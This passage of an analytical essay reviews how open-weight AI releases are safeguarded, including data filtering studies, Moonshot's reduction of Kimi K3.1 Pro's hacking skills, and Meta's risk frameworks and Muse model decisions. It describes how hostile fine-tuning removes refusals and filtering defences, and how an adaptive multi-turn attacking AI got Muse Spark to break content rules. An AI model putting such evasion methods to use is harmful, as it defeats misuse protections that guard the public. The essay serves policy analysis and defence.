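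On the second test the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of material the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, as an honest deployer might do, quickly broke the added defences but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

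This is the best evidence that a developer can put lasting protection into open weights, but 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But in 2026 Casper and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the O'Brien paper, called it unclear whether the need for data would be a serious obstacle.

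The filtered models could still use information given to them, and they answered well when the team supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question. A model with a search tool could therefore look up some of what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds. A defence applied after training made the models worse at using supplied documents, but none of the defences withstood supplied documents combined with fine-tuning.

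It is also uncertain how far the result extends to the models people worry about. The experimental models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only test questions. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wallace and colleagues that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that developers publish too little about their filtering to allow precise comparisons.

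Filtering seems to work better on specialised knowledge than on general behaviour. To help with virology, a model needs particular facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it can be rude or willing to help a criminal without any special knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could even make a model "naive", so that it fails to notice when someone is using it for a malicious purpose. That would be a problem for a firm that relies on the model to recognise misuse, and another reason for the firm to run a separate filter.

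### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a difficult case for data filtering, because finding a flaw to exploit it requires much the same knowledge as finding it to fix it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training and compared the result with a version trained with that material left in. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported growing concern about AI-powered cyberattacks at the time.

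*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without filtering, the new model had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and filtering removed only 9.5 points of that gain, about a sixth. One likely reason is that much of a model's hacking ability comes from programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so filtering at that stage could not erase what K3 had already learned.

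The scores are for the model as Moonshot released it, and an attacker could try to restore the lost ability with more training. That may be easier than restoring a lost ability in biology, because material on software flaws is probably much easier to collect than expert writing on dangerous viruses.

Moonshot aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. It succeeded on its own test, where the released version scored below DeepSeek's model and the uncut version would have scored above it. This approach measures marginal risk against other open models. Like NTIA's test, it lets risk build up from one release to the next. The released model still solved more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3.

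## 2025 and 2026: the safeguards Meta relied on for its own releases

In 2025, Meta set out rules for deciding which of its own models were safe to publish. Purple Llama plays only a minor part in these decisions. Meta judged Muse Spark safe to launch in April 2026 partly because of safeguards on its own servers. Those safeguards do not come with downloaded weights, so when Meta began publishing weights again that August, it needed a different argument that doing so was safe.

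### The framework and the letter

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on models that might help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack. Meta said this was a first version that it expected to update. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026 and added the risk that people lose control of an AI. Its change log records how Meta changed its response to each level of risk.

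| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Meta also widened the top two risk levels. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now a model qualifies if it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore count as high risk, though Meta can still release them if its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate. Its release decisions now depend much more than before on whether the safeguards work.

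On paper, Meta tests open-weight models more strictly than closed ones. It considers attackers who can only send prompts to a closed model, but says that for an open one it will also consider attackers who train the model further. Meta says it will itself train the open model on dangerous subjects to estimate its maximum capability.

Meta is less clear about what it compares a model with. The framework covers an outcome only if nobody could currently bring it about without general-purpose AI. But Meta defines its uplift studies, experiments that measure how much a model helps, as comparisons with people who have existing AI models. Like NTIA's test, that comparison could let through a series of small increases in risk.

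In July 2025, between the two versions, Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that helps individuals pursue their own goals. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Fortune (2025) contrasted the letter with his 2024 essay. The letter was less of a reversal than it seemed, because, as Fortune also noted, he had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to release openly.

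### Muse Spark stays on Meta's servers

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) noted that, unlike with Llama, few people would be able to use the model outside Meta's own products, "at least for the moment".

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that a public release would materially contribute to one of its catastrophic scenarios. It rated the risks from hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower. Under the 2025 rules, a "high" rating would have prevented release, although Muse Spark might not have received that rating under the older, narrower definition.

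Meta then added three kinds of safeguard: refusals on dangerous topics, systems to detect and deter persistent abuse, and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. With these in place, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and approved the model for Meta AI, its chatbot. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on launch day, also mentions filtering training data and adding product-level guardrails.

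Only two of these safeguards, the data filtering and the trained refusals, would carry over to a downloaded copy, and someone could remove the refusals. Meta could not detect or deter persistent abuse on someone else's computer.

The test results have the same limitation. On BioTIER, a test that includes requests for information useful in developing biological weapons, Muse Spark's refusal score was 98%, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Meta ran the test on the deployed system, so the score does not measure how often the weights alone would refuse. An attacking AI that adapted its approach over several messages got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time, more often than with either rival.

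Meta's example in the framework of an acceptable BioTIER result is at least 80% refusals or safe answers normally, and 40% under a typical set of attacks. Meta says it may ask for more for riskier releases. A 40% rate might be tolerable on a service whose operator can detect repeated attempts and ban the user, but it would do little to prevent misuse of a downloaded model, because an attacker can keep trying in private.

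Meta's assessment therefore supported running Muse Spark inside Meta AI but could not have justified publishing the weights, because publication would have removed some of the safeguards that made the risk acceptable. That is a sound safety reason to keep the model closed, though it does not show that safety was Meta's main motive.

The report also contains some evidence that publishing the weights would have added little risk. Meta tested models on steps it considers bottlenecks for an attacker. An unnamed open model outscored Muse Spark on the steps related to biological threats, 56.3 to 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. But Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3.

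Meta next widened access by offering an updated model to outside developers through an API, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Developers could build on the model, but Meta kept the weights.

### A new argument for wide access

On 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg made a new case for spreading AI widely. Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the 6,500-word essay as fantastical. Zuckerberg's main claim is that safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the flaws in every system. In his view, the greatest danger is a laboratory that builds a very powerful model and keeps it for itself.

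In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg relied partly on outside scrutiny of open models and on tools like Llama Guard. He now gives scrutiny a smaller role, mainly in the passage on cybersecurity, and does not mention any filter for people who run open models. Instead, he builds on his earlier argument that large, well-equipped actors can keep small ones in check. In 2024 he assumed that everyone would have models of a similar generation. He now says defenders will have more computing power and "in some cases" more advanced models, which is a reason to keep the best models closed for a while.

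Zuckerberg concedes that defenders need a head start in cybersecurity. He proposes that AI companies give the government engineers and unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access to the models. He expects wide access to make systems "definitively" more secure only once AI can verify that most of the world's code is secure. Until then, attackers can exploit any system that its owners have not yet repaired.

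He doesn't apply the thought experiment to biology, where it would be much less reassuring because experts in making viruses would not cancel each other out, even if everyone had one. He relies on controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of treatments, and notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. If harmful cases begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". That would come too late for copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

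Most of the essay argues for wide access, which doesn't require open weights. Meta could give billions of people a free chatbot while keeping the model on its own servers, and Zuckerberg promises free versions in any case. With open weights, people can hold their own copy of the model, so they don't depend on Meta's goodwill, but they can also remove the safeguards.

Zuckerberg also promises a private mode in which not even Meta can see what people ask their AI agents. That would make it harder to monitor users for signs of an attack, which was one of the safeguards Meta had relied on for Muse Spark. Automatic filters could still run inside the private system, but Meta's staff could not investigate suspicious patterns of requests, so its closed models would have some of the same problems as open weights.

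In the essay's most concrete safety measure, Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. Under the April framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk had decided whether to approve a model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported the change along with the new open models.

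This is a check if the directors use it, because executives could no longer relax the criteria on their own. But Zuckerberg does not say that the board can stop a release that fails its review, and he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. Austin (2026), Meta's former vice president of civil rights, found the essay refreshing at first glance but wondered "which Mark Zuckerberg wrote it", recalling the one who had invested in responsible-technology teams.

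### Muse Glimmer: limited ability as a safeguard

On the day the essay appeared, Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports the model's results on tests of biological and chemical knowledge, as well as those of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released that July. These can be compared with Meta's April results for Muse Spark.

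| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2 | 85.6 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 87.3 | 81.9 |

Muse Glimmer scored below both larger models on every test. Missing knowledge protects an open model better than refusals do, as with filtered training data, though Muse Glimmer's scores were only slightly lower on some of these tests. It probably gave attackers little that they could not already get from Kimi K3.

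Meta rated Muse Spark high risk in April. By August, anyone could download a Chinese model that beat it on three of the six tests in the table. This suggests that publishing Muse Spark would have added less risk in August than in April, though the comparison is rough because the test conditions may have differed.

### Muse Spark Open: extra training for open weights

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 and has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. According to the model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), the training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when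 it runs "without system guardrails".

Meta designed the extra training for cases Llama Guard cannot cover, where the person running the model doesn't install a filter. The training helps against someone who downloads the model and asks it for something dangerous, but it may not help against someone who fine-tunes the model first. Meta encourages fine-tuning for ordinary purposes, and PyTorch, the open-source software many developers use to train models, supported it on release day.

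Meta said the model met its thresholds for release, citing a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a new name for its release policy. That claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's April assessment, which rated the first Muse Spark high risk before safeguards, unless Meta had new evidence. The next version performed better in various areas. If Muse Spark 1.2 was at least as risky as the first, Meta needed safeguards that would still work after an attacker retrained the model, or evidence that the retrained model would add little to existing risks.

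The announcement offers neither. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but did not say whether it had tested the model after hostile fine-tuning, as the April framework called for. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Meta had also published the full Muse Spark report 20 days after that model's launch, but it could still have withdrawn the model if outside experts had found a mistake in the report.

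The announcement doesn't name any Purple Llama tool either. In the passage Lambert quotes, Meta recommends adding guardrails suited to each use, without saying which. But Meta had not withdrawn the older tools. Its developer site page for *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Llama Protections and a developer use guide in the same menu as the Muse models. A firm building on Muse Spark Open could still use those tools, though it might have to work out for itself which ones suited the new model.

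Meta itself still relied on one of them, LlamaFirewall, which the April framework lists among its protections against prompt injection. The project began as a way to help people running open models, and had become part of how Meta protected its own systems.

### Why Muse Wonder stayed closed

A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, referred to security and performance in explaining Meta's approach. These terms leave Meta's reasons unclear, because "security" could refer to the risk of misuse or to protecting the model from theft, and "performance" could refer to Muse Wonder's dangerous abilities or to its commercial value.

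Lambert's rankings make the choice look sensible on safety grounds. Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model but ranked behind two Chinese ones, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so publishing it added little to what an attacker could already download. Muse Wonder was close to the best closed models from OpenAI and Google, and publishing it might have added a lot.

The rankings make just as much sense commercially. Companies would have had little reason to pay Meta for a model weaker than free Chinese ones, but they might pay for Muse Wonder. Fortune (2026) observed in August that Llama had given Meta influence while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. *Life After Llama*, an article on the April launch, connected the closed Muse Spark with Meta's product ambitions and reported concern among developers who had built on Llama. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that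 even a two-month lead over competitors is "incredibly valuable". If Meta believes this, it has a strong reason not to publish its best model, however safe that model is.

The licence for Muse Spark Open also protects Meta's revenue. Companies that deploy the model need a separate agreement if their whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Lambert says other developers use such terms to claim a share of what hosting companies earn from their models. The model also has an acceptable use policy, but he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which is much smaller and worth less to a hosting company, under the permissive Apache licence.

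When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would therefore not have freed Meta from the duties that the exemption removes for smaller models.

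Under both explanations, Meta would publish its second-best model and keep its best, so it is impossible to tell from these releases which mattered more. A decision that only one of them explains would be more telling, such as Meta holding back a model with little commercial value because it failed tests after hostile fine-tuning. The extra training for Muse Spark Open is the best sign so far that safety influenced a release. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on a standard index of AI performance by about one point, a small loss that Meta had no obvious commercial reason to accept.
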